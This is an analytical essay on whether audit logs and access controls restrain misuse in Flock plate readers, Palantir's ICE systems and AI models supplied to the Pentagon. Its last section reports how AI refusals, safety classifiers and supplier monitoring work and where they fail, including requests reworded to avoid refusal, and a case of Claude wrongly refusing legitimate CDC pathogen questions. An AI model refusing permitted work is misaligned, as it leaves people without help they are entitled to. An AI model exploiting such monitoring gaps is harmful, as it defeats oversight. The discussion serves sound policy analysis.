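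Flock also says that the platform does not "process, store, or log any prohibited queries". An officer can therefore enter "immigration" as the reason for a search, be blocked by the filter, and enter "stolen vehicle" instead, leaving only the second reason in the log. The blocked attempt would have been the best evidence that the second reason was false. A chained log would not help, because the blocked attempt was never recorded.

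In December 2025, Flock replaced the required free-text reason with a menu of offence types based on the FBI's crime categories, and made the text box optional. The menu makes searches easier to count and compare, and an officer who selects "stolen vehicle" to look up an ex-partner's car has clearly lied. But officers no longer have to explain searches in their own words, and candid explanations exposed the searches in Texas and Danville. With a menu, the Texas sergeant could have chosen a category for a death investigation and never mentioned abortion.

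Flock Safety also lets agencies remove the search reason, the case number or both from the copies they release for public oversight. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* quotes a police reply to a records request, which said that network logs no longer included officers' names or licence plates from 11 December. The reply gave officer safety and active investigations as the reasons. Those are fair concerns, since a public log could warn a suspect that police are looking for a particular car. But a town can no longer tell from its network log whether an outside officer has repeatedly searched for the same car.

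### The changes of August 2026

In August 2026 the Washington Post reported that at least 50 officers had been accused of or charged with misusing plate readers, 46 of them with Flock's system. About a week later, Flock made two optional controls compulsory. *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026), another Post article, reprinted by the Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that officers would have to enter a case number for every search and that software called Audit Assistance would check all searches for abnormal activity. Only about a third of agencies had been using Audit Assistance. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said he had hoped that local lawmakers would require the controls.

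Officers can skip the case number in an emergency, according to The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse*. Jay Stanley of the ACLU had recommended case numbers because they "make lying harder and detection easier", though only in a department that cares enough to check.

Flock won't disclose what Audit Assistance treats as abnormal, because officers could use the criteria to avoid detection. Keeping them secret also prevents outsiders from judging how many improper searches the software misses or how many honest ones it flags. The Record reports that the system will suspend a user's account during a review, but the Post says Flock was still considering this. At the rates in the earlier example, automatic suspension would lock out users for about twelve honest searches for every improper one, and police chiefs would soon ask Flock to make the software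 less sensitive.

Two other changes depend less on reading logs. Flock cut the default storage time for plate scans from 30 days to seven, which limits how far back a stalker can look, whatever reason they enter. Agencies can still choose a longer period. Agencies can also now block outside searches tied to immigration (Rankin and Lauer, 2026), but this control again relies on the officer to state the purpose honestly.

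Langley has argued that misuse cases prove the logs work: "Flock actually found cops that abused their power". One of the company's investors called the number of cases "infinitesimally small". The 46 known Flock cases are about one for every 3,000 active users. But these cases don't show the true rate of misuse, because the number of officers caught depends on how hard anyone looked. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, December 2026) reported that the company planned to put more resources into preventing abuse despite the cuts.

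### Who reads the log

Like Palantir, Flock leaves most of the log review to its customers, who do catch some misuse by their own staff. Flock says that a department in Albany, Georgia, dismissed five officers after Audit Assistance flagged their searches. The Institute for Justice (2026), a civil liberties law firm, lists a case in Channahon, Illinois, where an audit led the police to put an officer on leave. But KSL surveyed more than 30 agencies in Utah and found that they differ a good deal in how they audit plate searches.

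An internal audit doesn't help when the person in charge of the log is misusing the system. In Braselton, Georgia, the police chief searched for the cars of a former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, according to public logs on Have I Been Flocked. State agents arrested him in November 2025 on charges that included stalking, and he died before trial. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal affairs detective in connection with misuse of Flock. The detective had been investigating another officer for the same thing.

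An agency also has little control over how outsiders use its cameras. Bluffton, South Carolina, has civilian audits and software that looks for anomalies, but these cover only searches by its own police. Thousands of outside agencies can also search the town's cameras, according to *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026), an article by the campaign group DeFlock The USA.

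A state official with power over both the agencies and the supplier can do more. After the Texas case, the Illinois Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, audited a sample of 12 police agencies. State law bars the use of plate data for immigration status investigations. The auditors found that Flock had given US border officers access to Illinois cameras through a pilot programme. Flock's leadership did not know about the pilot, according to a statement from Giannoulias's office in the Wednesday Journal (2025). Giannoulias concluded that Flock had broken state law, Capitol News Illinois reports, though he did not say that the border officers' searches concerned immigration. Flock paused its federal pilots nationwide. Weeks later the auditors found border officers using data from another Illinois police department through a Motorola system, and Giannoulias ordered that access shut off too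 (Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*).

The pause did not end federal use everywhere. In September 2026, police in Chico, California, confirmed that federal immigration authorities had used the city's plate readers as recently as that summer, according to American Community Media's *Chico PD Confirms ICE Access, Data Loss in New Report* (2026). An audit in San Francisco found that federal agencies had searched the police department's plate data, according to Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros's *Feds ‘improperly’ accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (2026).

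Courts can punish misuse, but someone has to bring them the log. A judge denied the restraining order that the Braselton chief's former girlfriend requested in August 2025 because she had no evidence of current stalking. The evidence was in Flock's logs, which she could not get from the department he ran. In Jerome County, Idaho, the attorney general brought no charges against a sheriff even though investigators knew he had repeatedly searched for his wife's car. The sheriff said he had been testing the system, and misusing a plate reader was not a crime in its own right in Idaho, which was part of the reason he was not charged.

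Members of the public have found cases that the police missed. In Milwaukee, a woman checked her license plate on the website Have I Been Flocked, and prosecutors later alleged that an officer she had dated had run 179 searches for her and a former partner. International Business Times UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations* reports that each log entry gave "investigation" as the reason. The public cannot discipline an officer, but voters can press a city to cancel its contract, and Los Angeles and several other cities have cancelled theirs.

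This kind of scrutiny depends on what the released logs contain. If they had left out license plates, the Milwaukee woman could not have found her own car in them. A regulator could read the full log in confidence, and the public could get a version that replaces each officer's name and each plate with the same code each time it appears. Readers could then see that one officer had searched for one car 179 times, and ask the regulator to find out why.

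## When the agency runs the controls: Palantir and US immigration enforcement

Flock made case numbers compulsory for every police department on its network. Palantir instead leaves most such choices to each agency's administrators. That makes the "protected" condition harder to meet, because the agency bound by the legal limit can change the control or switch it off.

ICE is the best-documented example. Feng and Stanley (2026) report in an ACLU article, *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*, that Palantir has run ICE's Investigative Case Management system (ICM) since 2014. Agents use ICM to keep and search case files, and a search can return someone's phone records, family relationships and immigration history. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay $30 million for ImmigrationOS, an extension that helps the agency choose whom to arrest and track who has left the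 country. Officers also use a newer Palantir app, ELITE, which shows the probable addresses of people they may deport.

### Palantir's case and EFF's answer

Palantir (2026) defended this work in a letter of 6 March to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had asked how the company's human rights policy applied to ICE. Much of the letter is about the separation between customers. Each customer has its own installation of the software, called an instance, and Palantir describes the instances as "legally, technically, and operationally distinct". ICE therefore doesn't gain access to another department's records by using the same supplier. Palantir says that sharing agreements and government oversight govern transfers of data between departments, and that any sharing it facilitates follows the Privacy Act of 1974, the main US law on how federal agencies handle records about people.

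Within an instance, Palantir says, an "indelible audit log" covers every interaction with the platform from the moment data enters it. The company also concedes in the letter that "there is always the risk of misuse", as with any tool, and says it builds its software to help customers investigate it.

Separate instances are a good answer to the fear that Palantir is building one giant government database, but they don't restrict what ICE does in its own instance. EFF replied that it had never alleged a single database. Its concern was that an ICE agent can search many sources through one screen, which may differ little in practice from a single database, either for the agent or for the person in the records.

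EFF objected mainly that Palantir had answered a question about human rights by describing laws and procedures. An agency can follow both and still do serious harm, so EFF wants to judge the company by outcomes. It also pointed out that authoritarian regimes have kept extensive logs of their own abuses. In EFF's view, a log protects people only if someone uses it to detect harm and then changes the design, the access or the contract.

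On legal limits alone, Palantir has the stronger argument in part of this exchange, because such limits require only compliance with the law. EFF also asked which reports of misuse Palantir had received, what it had changed in response and when. The company gave no examples and said its contracts restrict how specific it can be. It could probably have given a yearly count of investigations without revealing anything about a case, and that would have been some evidence that anyone uses the log.

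Palantir was more candid with its own staff. In April 2025 it wrote on an internal wiki page that "many risks will not be within our means to address", and that some were "fully baked into the equation" once the company agreed to do the work. 404 Media published the full page in *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*.

### From one address to a neighbourhood

ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement) gathers addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services and other sources and puts potential targets on a map, according to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*. Each person has a "confidence score" for their current address and a dossier that can include a photo, a date of birth and an immigration file number. A senior ICE official said in May 2026 that officers could reach records on 20 million people from their phones, according to 404 Media's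 *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones*.

In its letter, Palantir describes the app as a way to find specific, known people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges. It says the data also shows whether a court has paused someone's removal or whether their immigration status rules it out. That could prevent unlawful arrests if officers check this information. Palantir denies that the app's purpose is to rank places where many detainable people might live.

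An ICE official, under oath in an Oregon case, described a use much like the one Palantir denied. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026), a hostile blog post, reproduces the testimony as 404 Media published it. The official compared ELITE to Google Maps and said that officers would not visit a house with a single pin and a 10% chance that the person lived there, but would "go to a more dense population". *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that officers have used the app to look for "target rich" areas, where many people have an "immigration nexus". Feng and Stanley explain that this term covers anyone who has dealt with an immigration agency, including naturalised citizens.

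Palantir's account concerns what the app is for and the testimony concerns what officers did with it, so both may be accurate. A tool that finds individuals can easily become one that finds neighbourhoods. Suppose an officer can visit either a house with one pin or a block of forty flats with one pin each, and every address has a confidence score of 10%:

| | House | Block of flats |
|---|---|---|
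| Pins | 1 | 40 |
| Chance that each address is right | 10% | 10% |
| Targets the officer can expect to find | 0.1 | 4 |
| Chance of at least one target | 10% | about 99% |

(The last figure is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, which assumes that the scores are true probabilities and the errors are independent.) The block is the better choice for an officer who has to make arrests. But on average 36 of the 40 addresses are wrong, so officers who knock on every door will mostly meet people other than the app's targets.

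A rule that checks each record separately would not prevent this, because every pin might belong to someone with a removal order. The supplier would need a rule about what the map shows, such as hiding every address with a score below 75% or showing an address only after the officer has entered a name. Both rules are easy to state and to code, but they would make it harder for ICE, the customer, to do what the Oregon official described.

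ICE's instructions for the app go in the opposite direction. EFF cites a leaked user guide for "Special Operations" with instructions for operators to disable filters to "display all targets within a Special Operations dataset". These may be ordinary display filters, like the price filter in an online shop, so clearing them may not necessarily remove any legal safeguard. Skinner quotes the guide's reference to "groups of pre-defined aliens specifically targeted by Leadership for action". These groups closely resemble the director's list in the invented agency. The people on ICE's lists may all be lawful targets, but whoever compiles a list decides that, and an officer who opens it sees only the result.

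The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, also decides how strictly federal AI rules apply to the app. A White House memorandum requires agencies to manage the risks of any AI system that is "high impact". DHS has classified ELITE as not high impact because, it says, the app produces "normalized address data" and is not supposed to be a "principal basis" for legally significant decisions. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues think DHS therefore probably has no duty under the memorandum to apply the extra safeguards, and they are unsure whether anyone could challenge the classification. Feng and Stanley report that DHS promises human oversight and additional verification of ELITE's output in its public inventory of AI systems, but they doubt this will happen in practice.

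The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act might also apply. It can require a formal agreement between agencies that match their computer records about people. Agencies must also give each person notice and a chance to check the information before acting against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues say that no such agreement for ELITE is public, but that too little is known about the app to tell whether the act covers it. Sharma (2026) argues more broadly, in *The Immigration Enforcement Hydra Without a Kill Switch*, that automated immigration enforcement sidesteps institutional accountability.

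### New officers without completed background checks

On 3 September 2026, The Intercept reported that ICE had given new deportation officers access to ELITE before they passed their background checks. The app arrived during the winter enforcement surge in Minneapolis, just after ICE had hurriedly added more than 12,000 employees. One officer from that intake called ELITE "one of the first applications they give new officers" and said, "You can access it without full background clearance" (Loftus, 2026, *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*).

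The officer spoke anonymously, but the account has other support. Five ICE officials who work in different regions told Loftus that deportation officers without completed checks were still working in their areas, including some hired almost a year earlier. Reuters had separately reported in early 2026 that thousands of recruits had started work before their checks were complete. Neither DHS nor Palantir responded to The Intercept's questions. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief of staff to the deputy secretary of homeland security, said on the record that such hiring "never happened in previous administrations" and that it let unvetted staff "access and potentially misuse data". This is fairly strong evidence that ICE gave out access too early, but it isn't evidence that any of the new officers misused the app.

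The missing control is about as simple as a control can be. In the notation of the earlier address rule, it would take one more line:

```
    AND u.background_check = "complete"
```

The test has a yes-or-no answer, and ICE knows the answer for each officer. Two older Palantir systems at ICE differed in whether they automatically enforced this kind of test. ICM suspended a user's account when the background check expired, while FALCON, an analytics platform that ICE retired in 2022, had "no automatic deprovisioning triggers", according to a 2020 email quoted in Biometric Update's *Palantir, ICE and the quiet expansion of a biometric dragnet*. Palantir supplied both systems, so the difference probably came from how they were set up. Leaders who wanted thousands of recruits on the street quickly had a reason to leave the test out of ELITE.

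The Intercept also reported that the government never published a privacy impact assessment for ELITE, though the law requires one. Agencies use these assessments to explain which personal data a system uses, why, and what protects it. They are one of the few ways for outsiders to learn how administrators have configured a system. In April 2025, Palantir told staff on its wiki that it was helping ICE update its privacy documents so that public reporting would be faithful and lawful, but almost a year and a half later the public still had no assessment of ELITE.

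### Medicaid records in a chat window

In its letter, Palantir relies heavily on agreements and law to govern the data that ICE receives from other departments. In 2026 a federal court in California tried to hold ICE to such a limit on records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

More than 20 states had sued to stop the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) from sharing Medicaid records with ICE. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria allowed CMS to share some details, such as home addresses, about immigrants in those states who lacked lawful status. In January CMS sent ICE much more. One file covered refugees in Minnesota and included US citizens. Another, sent on 7 January, held data on millions of people, many of them in the country legally. ICE passed the 7 January file to Palantir, according to Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid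 data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), an NPR report.

Chhabria paused the sharing in late May, after officials admitted the error, and ICE was supposed to delete the data. In July the government told the court that CMS had sent the same file again by mistake. ICE deleted the new copy and said nobody had used it for law enforcement. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen ICE users still had the January version. ICE section chief Alberto Briseno then told the court it was technically difficult to promise that ICE had found "every possible variation of the file".

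When the states asked how the government had made sure Palantir deleted its copy, they learned that ICE had sent the file in a Microsoft Teams chat. Officials had deleted the file from the chat, and they produced a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete it too. Palantir later said it had purged the data, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*.

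The file passed between two agencies and then through a chat window, and copies stayed on users' machines or drives. An indelible log would not have recorded these transfers and copies, because it starts when data enters the platform. The court was more effective because it could stop the flow of data and make an ICE official answer in writing, but it had to rely on ICE to search its own systems, and ICE missed copies the first time.

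Voter records followed a similar path that summer. A July report by ICE's investigative branch stated that voter data from six states was "pending Palantir entry" into ELITE, after the branch's innovation lab had combined it with other information. Knutson (2026), in *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel's Palantir, new documents show*, describes the report, which was released through a freedom of information lawsuit. Palantir has said that it hosts ELITE but does not control or retain the data. Knutson thinks the July report suggests otherwise. Palantir's statement and the report are consistent if its staff load data on ICE's instructions. But staff who load voter data into a deportation app are well placed to ask why it belongs there, and Palantir's letter describes no step that requires them to.

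### Changing a rule under an indelible log

The director in the invented agency has no need to tamper with the log. On a Monday morning the director phones an administrator and asks for a small change to the address rule. By Friday evening the log looks like this:

```
Mon 07:55  administrator  changes rule view_address
                          old: removal order in force
                          new: removal order in force OR person on list D
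Mon 08:10  officer 1      views address (person on list D)      permit
Mon 08:12  officer 2      views address (person on list D)      permit
   ...     4,000 more searches, all "permit"
Fri 18:20  administrator  changes rule view_address back
```

Nobody has erased or altered a line of the log. A reviewer who samples the officers' searches will find that the engine permitted every one under the rule in force at the time, and software that flags unusual officers will find none. Only the first and last lines show what happened. The log therefore protects people only if it records rule changes as carefully as searches and someone outside the agency reviews those changes.

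Palantir says its log covers "all platform interactions", which would seem to include an administrator's edits. That record is useful because a later director, an inspector or a court could work out from two lines which 4,000 searches to examine. Before systems of this kind, an official who wanted a list of addresses could send a clerk to a filing cabinet without leaving a trace.

Controls that customers run themselves can also catch misuse by individual employees when leaders want them to. According to Palantir's wiki page, the ICE office that investigates the agency's own employees and handles complaints of detainee abuse began using ICM in 2024. If an officer looks up a former partner in ICM, that office has the means and a reason to find out.

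The case against relying on such controls is that they depend on the agency's leaders, or on outsiders who step in late. Neither the log nor the permissions stop the director's searches on Monday. By the time a court reads the log, the agency may have deported the people on the list. Outsiders also need to know that there is something to ask for, which is hard to learn when an agency publishes no privacy assessment. Feng and Stanley quote Palantir's chief executive as claiming that its tools ensure that "the state and its agents can see only what ought to be seen". In practice, ICE's administrators, who work for ICE's leaders, decide what an ICE officer ought to see.

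Palantir could make a few of these decisions itself instead of leaving them to ICE. It hosts ELITE, so it could in principle build in a minimum confidence score or a check for background clearance and give ICE's administrators no way to remove it. Fixed settings like these would be the only controls in the product that bound ICE's leaders as well as its officers. Palantir could also send every change to an access rule to an inspector outside ICE. ICE might have refused fixed settings, which would depart from Palantir's stated position that customers define what can be done with their data, but Palantir seems to have had some bargaining power. According to the wiki page, FALCON had almost 3,700 active users when ICE retired it, and ICE's own replacement had attracted only a small fraction of that number after five years of development. When ICE justified buying ImmigrationOS without competition,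 it called Palantir the only provider able to meet its needs.

### A record about an observer in Maine

A lawsuit in Maine provides a real test of both halves of the argument. In January 2026 ICE sent 24 teams to the state for an operation called Catch of the Day, and some residents watched and filmed the agents in public. Four of them are suing, and the government has asked the court to dismiss the case. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed on 2 October, gives their account.

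According to the motion, an agent phoned one of the observers, Carlyn Williams, warned that she could end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist, and entered a classification for her in an investigative database. The public version of the filing blacks out the classification but identifies the records as part of ICM and TECS, a system that border officers use for screening. The plaintiffs say that officers detained Williams and her spouse at the Canadian border months later because of the record. The same agent allegedly labelled other observers for being "professional protestors".

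Palantir's letter had said that the border agency CBP is not a customer, and that the company had no part in any database of protesters and knew of none. Both statements may be true. But Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reports that ICE's records in the Palantir system can feed CBP's screening, so what an agent types into ICE's instance can lead CBP to detain someone. And agents don't need a protester database if they can open a file on a protester in the ordinary case system. Michigan Public's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026) reports that federal officials similarly deny keeping a database that tracks US citizens but acknowledge collecting information on some protesters.

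At first the government told the court that a few officers had made empty threats, against department policy. In March Judge John Woodcock refused an emergency order because the plaintiffs did not yet have enough evidence, as Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs then obtained documents and testimony about two of the 24 teams, including the record on Williams and a message from the operation's command centre. Some agents had been leading observers back to the observers' own homes, which the plaintiffs call intimidation. When one team reported on observers it was dealing with, the centre replied, "Take em home." The department's official witness testified that agents who do this "are [acting] within their scope".

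Stored records helped to test the government's first account, much as defenders of such systems would predict. This happened because a court ordered the agency to hand them over, and only for the teams the order covered. The same records changed nothing inside the agency. The plaintiffs say that no agent was disciplined, and if the department regards the conduct as permitted, even a perfect internal audit would have found no breach. Williams and her spouse have stopped observing immigration operations.

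The plaintiffs filed their final brief on the injunction on 16 October, according to Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026). Among other things, they want the court to order ICE to archive the record on Williams, remove her classification and not restore it without an independent, lawful basis. Software could carry out most of that order by blocking the classification on her file. But ICE's administrators would install the block, and ICE could later decide for itself that it had a lawful basis for restoring the classification. The court could guard against this by requiring ICE to send the court and the plaintiffs' lawyers every later log entry for that file, including any change to the block.

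## AI models: refusals, monitoring and what the supplier can see

An AI model's refusals come from how the supplier trained it, so nobody at an agency can change them with a short edit, the way an ICE administrator can change an access rule in Palantir's software. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes the consumer version of ChatGPT declining to help rank targets for drone strikes. In principle, a refusal like this could stop an agency's director as well as its officers, because it doesn't depend on the user's rank.

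The fullest public account of such controls in government use comes from a lawsuit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026) describes how the controls on Claude work, largely from undisputed facts.

### Training, live safeguards and a usage policy

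According to the court, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes the model's behaviour, safeguards that run while people use it, and a usage policy.

Roughly speaking, developers train a model by giving it many requests, scoring its answers, and adjusting the numbers inside it so that the answers they prefer become more likely. Eventually the model declines most requests that resemble the ones its developers wanted it to decline.

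A policy engine is much easier to predict than a trained model, because an engineer can read its rules. A trained model's refusals are not written out as rules, so people have to try requests on it to learn what it refuses. Anthropic also can't update a Claude model like ordinary software. The court notes that Anthropic must train a new model to replace the old one completely.

Training handles requests that nobody foresaw better than written rules do. A model might decline to "find out where my ex has moved to" even if no rule mentions former partners. But if an officer leaves out the word "ex", the model has no reason to decline. The policy engine would check whether the person has a removal order, while a model has only the text it is given unless someone connects it to the case files.

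The live safeguards can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful while it is happening, and can sometimes intervene. Such safeguards usually rely on a classifier, a separate model that scores how closely a request or an answer resembles a forbidden use. Like a policy engine, a classifier can sit between the user and the product, but it produces a score instead of a decision, so someone has to choose the score at which the system blocks a request.

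Suppose two officers in the invented agency each ask an AI model to "summarise where these 200 people have been this month". One officer's list contains only people under final removal orders, and the other officer's is the director's unlawful list. If the classifier sees only the request and the names, it has no basis for scoring the two differently. If both score 0.7, a cut-off of 0.6 would block both and a cut-off of 0.8 would permit both. A better classifier wouldn't help, because only the court's records show who is under a final removal order.

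Under Anthropic's usage policy, users agree not to use Claude for certain things. The policy's written rules resemble those in a policy engine, but no engine applies them, so Anthropic can ban uses defined too vaguely for any software to test.

Refusals and classifiers can both fail, either by accident or because a user sets out to defeat them.

### Claude Gov

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The protections on it differ from those on the commercial version:

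| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes what the model declines | Tailored to national security users |
| Live safeguards | Detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for prompts but cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | The standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, but still no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |

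The looser policy allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive explained why the company kept the other two bans (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's AI models are not reliable enough to run weapons that select and attack targets without a human. He also argued that surveillance law has fallen behind, because the US government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. The surveillance ban was therefore meant to forbid some things that no statute forbids, and it bound the Pentagon only through a contract.

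Anthropic had no technical way to enforce that contract. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" and found that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Anthropic could not see the prompts or risk scores, and it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model after deployment. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

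These facts came out because the Pentagon had accused Anthropic of having too much control. An under secretary warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it had no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* reported in April 2026, and the government later backed away from its claim. The evidence that Anthropic could not sabotage military operations also showed that it had no way to stop Claude being used in a forbidden one.

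The government still worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivering it. Training is the only one of the three layers that lets a supplier block anything inside a deployment it can't reach, because the effects of training are part of the model. But the Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it. Testers give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. Tests like these should find lawful work that the model refuses, but the Pentagon has less reason to look for forbidden work that the model agrees to do.

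The risk scores seem like a missed opportunity. Claude Gov already produces them, and a daily count of high scores would reveal little about any operation. If the system sent that count to an inspector outside the Pentagon, the inspector could ask to see the prompts behind a sudden rise. That would require no change to the model and give the supplier no access to secrets, though the Pentagon would have to agree or Congress would have to require it.

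### OpenAI's supplier-run deployment

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. In its account of the deal, OpenAI criticises other AI companies for weakening their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. The court's description of Claude Gov supports much of that criticism.

OpenAI says that its models run only in the cloud, with safeguards that the company operates and can change, including classifiers that it can update during the deployment. It says it has not given the Pentagon models without safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". According to OpenAI, this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, which are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes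 automated decisions.

If the deployment works as OpenAI describes, it has advantages over Claude Gov. OpenAI runs a classifier that can block requests, and its staff can correct the classifier's mistakes within days, without training a new model. They can also compare requests, so 20,000 requests in a week to summarise a person's travel would stand out even if each looked harmless alone.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the cleared staff read prompts or can stop a particular use. Under the amended contract that The Intercept obtained, OpenAI engineers are to help government employees set up and use the system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. These engineers may well notice misuse, but their job is to make the product useful to the customer.

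Keeping a model in the cloud prevents a drone from carrying its own copy, but does not necessarily prevent a cloud system from sending the drone orders. OpenAI is therefore too confident when it says that its system cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model running on "edge" devices, such as a computer aboard a drone. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* points out that cloud networks can potentially run automated decision-making systems too, although they are easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong.

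### Which contract terms a classifier could test

OpenAI's public red line is "No use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance." The contract's wording is narrower. The February text, as OpenAI published it, prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". After public criticism, the parties added on 2 March that nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and agreed that this bars "deliberate" tracking, including with personal data bought from companies.

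To enforce these terms, software would need facts that are mostly missing from a request:

| Term in the contract | What someone must know to apply it | What a classifier could do |
|---|---|---|
| "Intentionally" used for domestic surveillance | The user's aim, and whether the people are Americans | Flag requests that mention both |
| "Deliberate" tracking with bought data | The user's aim, and where the data came from | Flag it if the data carries a label showing its source |
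| "Unconstrained" monitoring | Which legal and internal limits apply to the whole programme | Very little |
| No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | What the law and policy require, and whether a person really decides | Flag requests to select or attack targets |

Suppose an analyst looking for one foreign spy loads a purchased file with the locations of two million phones, nearly all American, and asks which were near a certain warehouse last Tuesday. The model processes the movements of almost two million Americans, but the analyst could say that any surveillance of them was incidental. A classifier could detect the large file and the American numbers, but not the analyst's intention. Tschantz and colleagues found that even a complete log of someone's actions often fits more than one purpose, and a classifier usually has much less than that.

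"Unconstrained" is even harder to test. Read literally, it might permit any monitoring that is subject to some rule, however weak. To decide whether a programme is constrained, a reviewer would have to examine its legal basis, approvals and retention periods, and prompts need not include any of this information.

An engineer could write a rule that software can check, such as "block any request that covers the records of more than 100 Americans". The system would need reliable labels for nationality, and the rule would block some lawful work, so the Pentagon would probably resist it. But OpenAI's classifiers and the Pentagon's lawyers could then apply the same test, which the present wording does not allow.

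The easiest restriction to enforce is the one on who may use the service. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use OpenAI's service without a new agreement. OpenAI could enforce this without a classifier by giving those agencies no accounts, though an authorised user could still pass the model's answers to the NSA.

### Anthropic's criticism and the missing results

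Amodei attacked the deal in a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in early March. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he estimated that safeguards like OpenAI's are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He mainly argued that a model cannot determine whether a human is involved in a decision, whether the data it analyses comes from Americans, or whether people consented to its collection. He also called refusals unreliable. Palantir had offered Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier meant to block certain uses, but Amodei dismissed it as a way to placate unhappy employees.

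The percentages are a rival's impression, and Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei apologised after the memo leaked. But his argument about missing facts is sound and applies equally to Claude. Anthropic had insisted on clear bans in its contract but had no way to see a breach. OpenAI says it can see how the Pentagon uses its models, but it accepted contract wording that makes a breach harder to recognise.

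In its published defence, OpenAI says it relies on several layers of safeguards together and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. Layering safeguards is reasonable if they fail for different reasons, but several of these would fail for the same reason. If nobody at OpenAI knows where a dataset came from, the classifier can't flag it, the engineers can't object to it, and the company doesn't know of a breach that would let it end the contract.

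Amodei also noted that the defence secretary could change the Pentagon's policy on human control of weapons without anyone else's approval. OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text dates the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to January 2023, but it also refers to "Department policy" without a date, so the parties could dispute which version applies.

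Outsiders can't yet judge how well the safeguards work. OpenAI wrote on 28 February that it was "confident" the Pentagon could not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. On 4 March Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's head of US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The Decoder reports that the parties had set aside three months to settle questions including the technical mechanisms. OpenAI appears to have published no results since then, such as how many requests its classifiers have blocked or what they missed in tests. The contract has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it before releasing the document to The Intercept in September.

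### The CDC's refused prompts

Blocking too much also causes problems. In 2025, the US public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Internet Governance Project, a group that comments on technology policy, says this happened because CDC staff have good reason to ask about pathogens, while Anthropic guards against people who want to make biological weapons. It also claims that Anthropic programmed the model to reject the word "pathogen" itself. The court gave a simpler and more reliable explanation, which is that the CDC had the general model instead of one suited to its work.

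A question about how a virus spreads might come from an epidemiologist or from someone planning an attack. A supplier that serves the public has to give both the same answer unless it knows who is asking. At a public health agency, a wrong refusal can delay urgent work, and staff who are wrongly refused several times may switch to a product with fewer safeguards.

The incident was minor. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Treating a trusted customer differently from the public was a sensible remedy, but it can weaken a limit on that customer, because the supplier relaxes the model's refusals for the organisation the limit is supposed to restrain.

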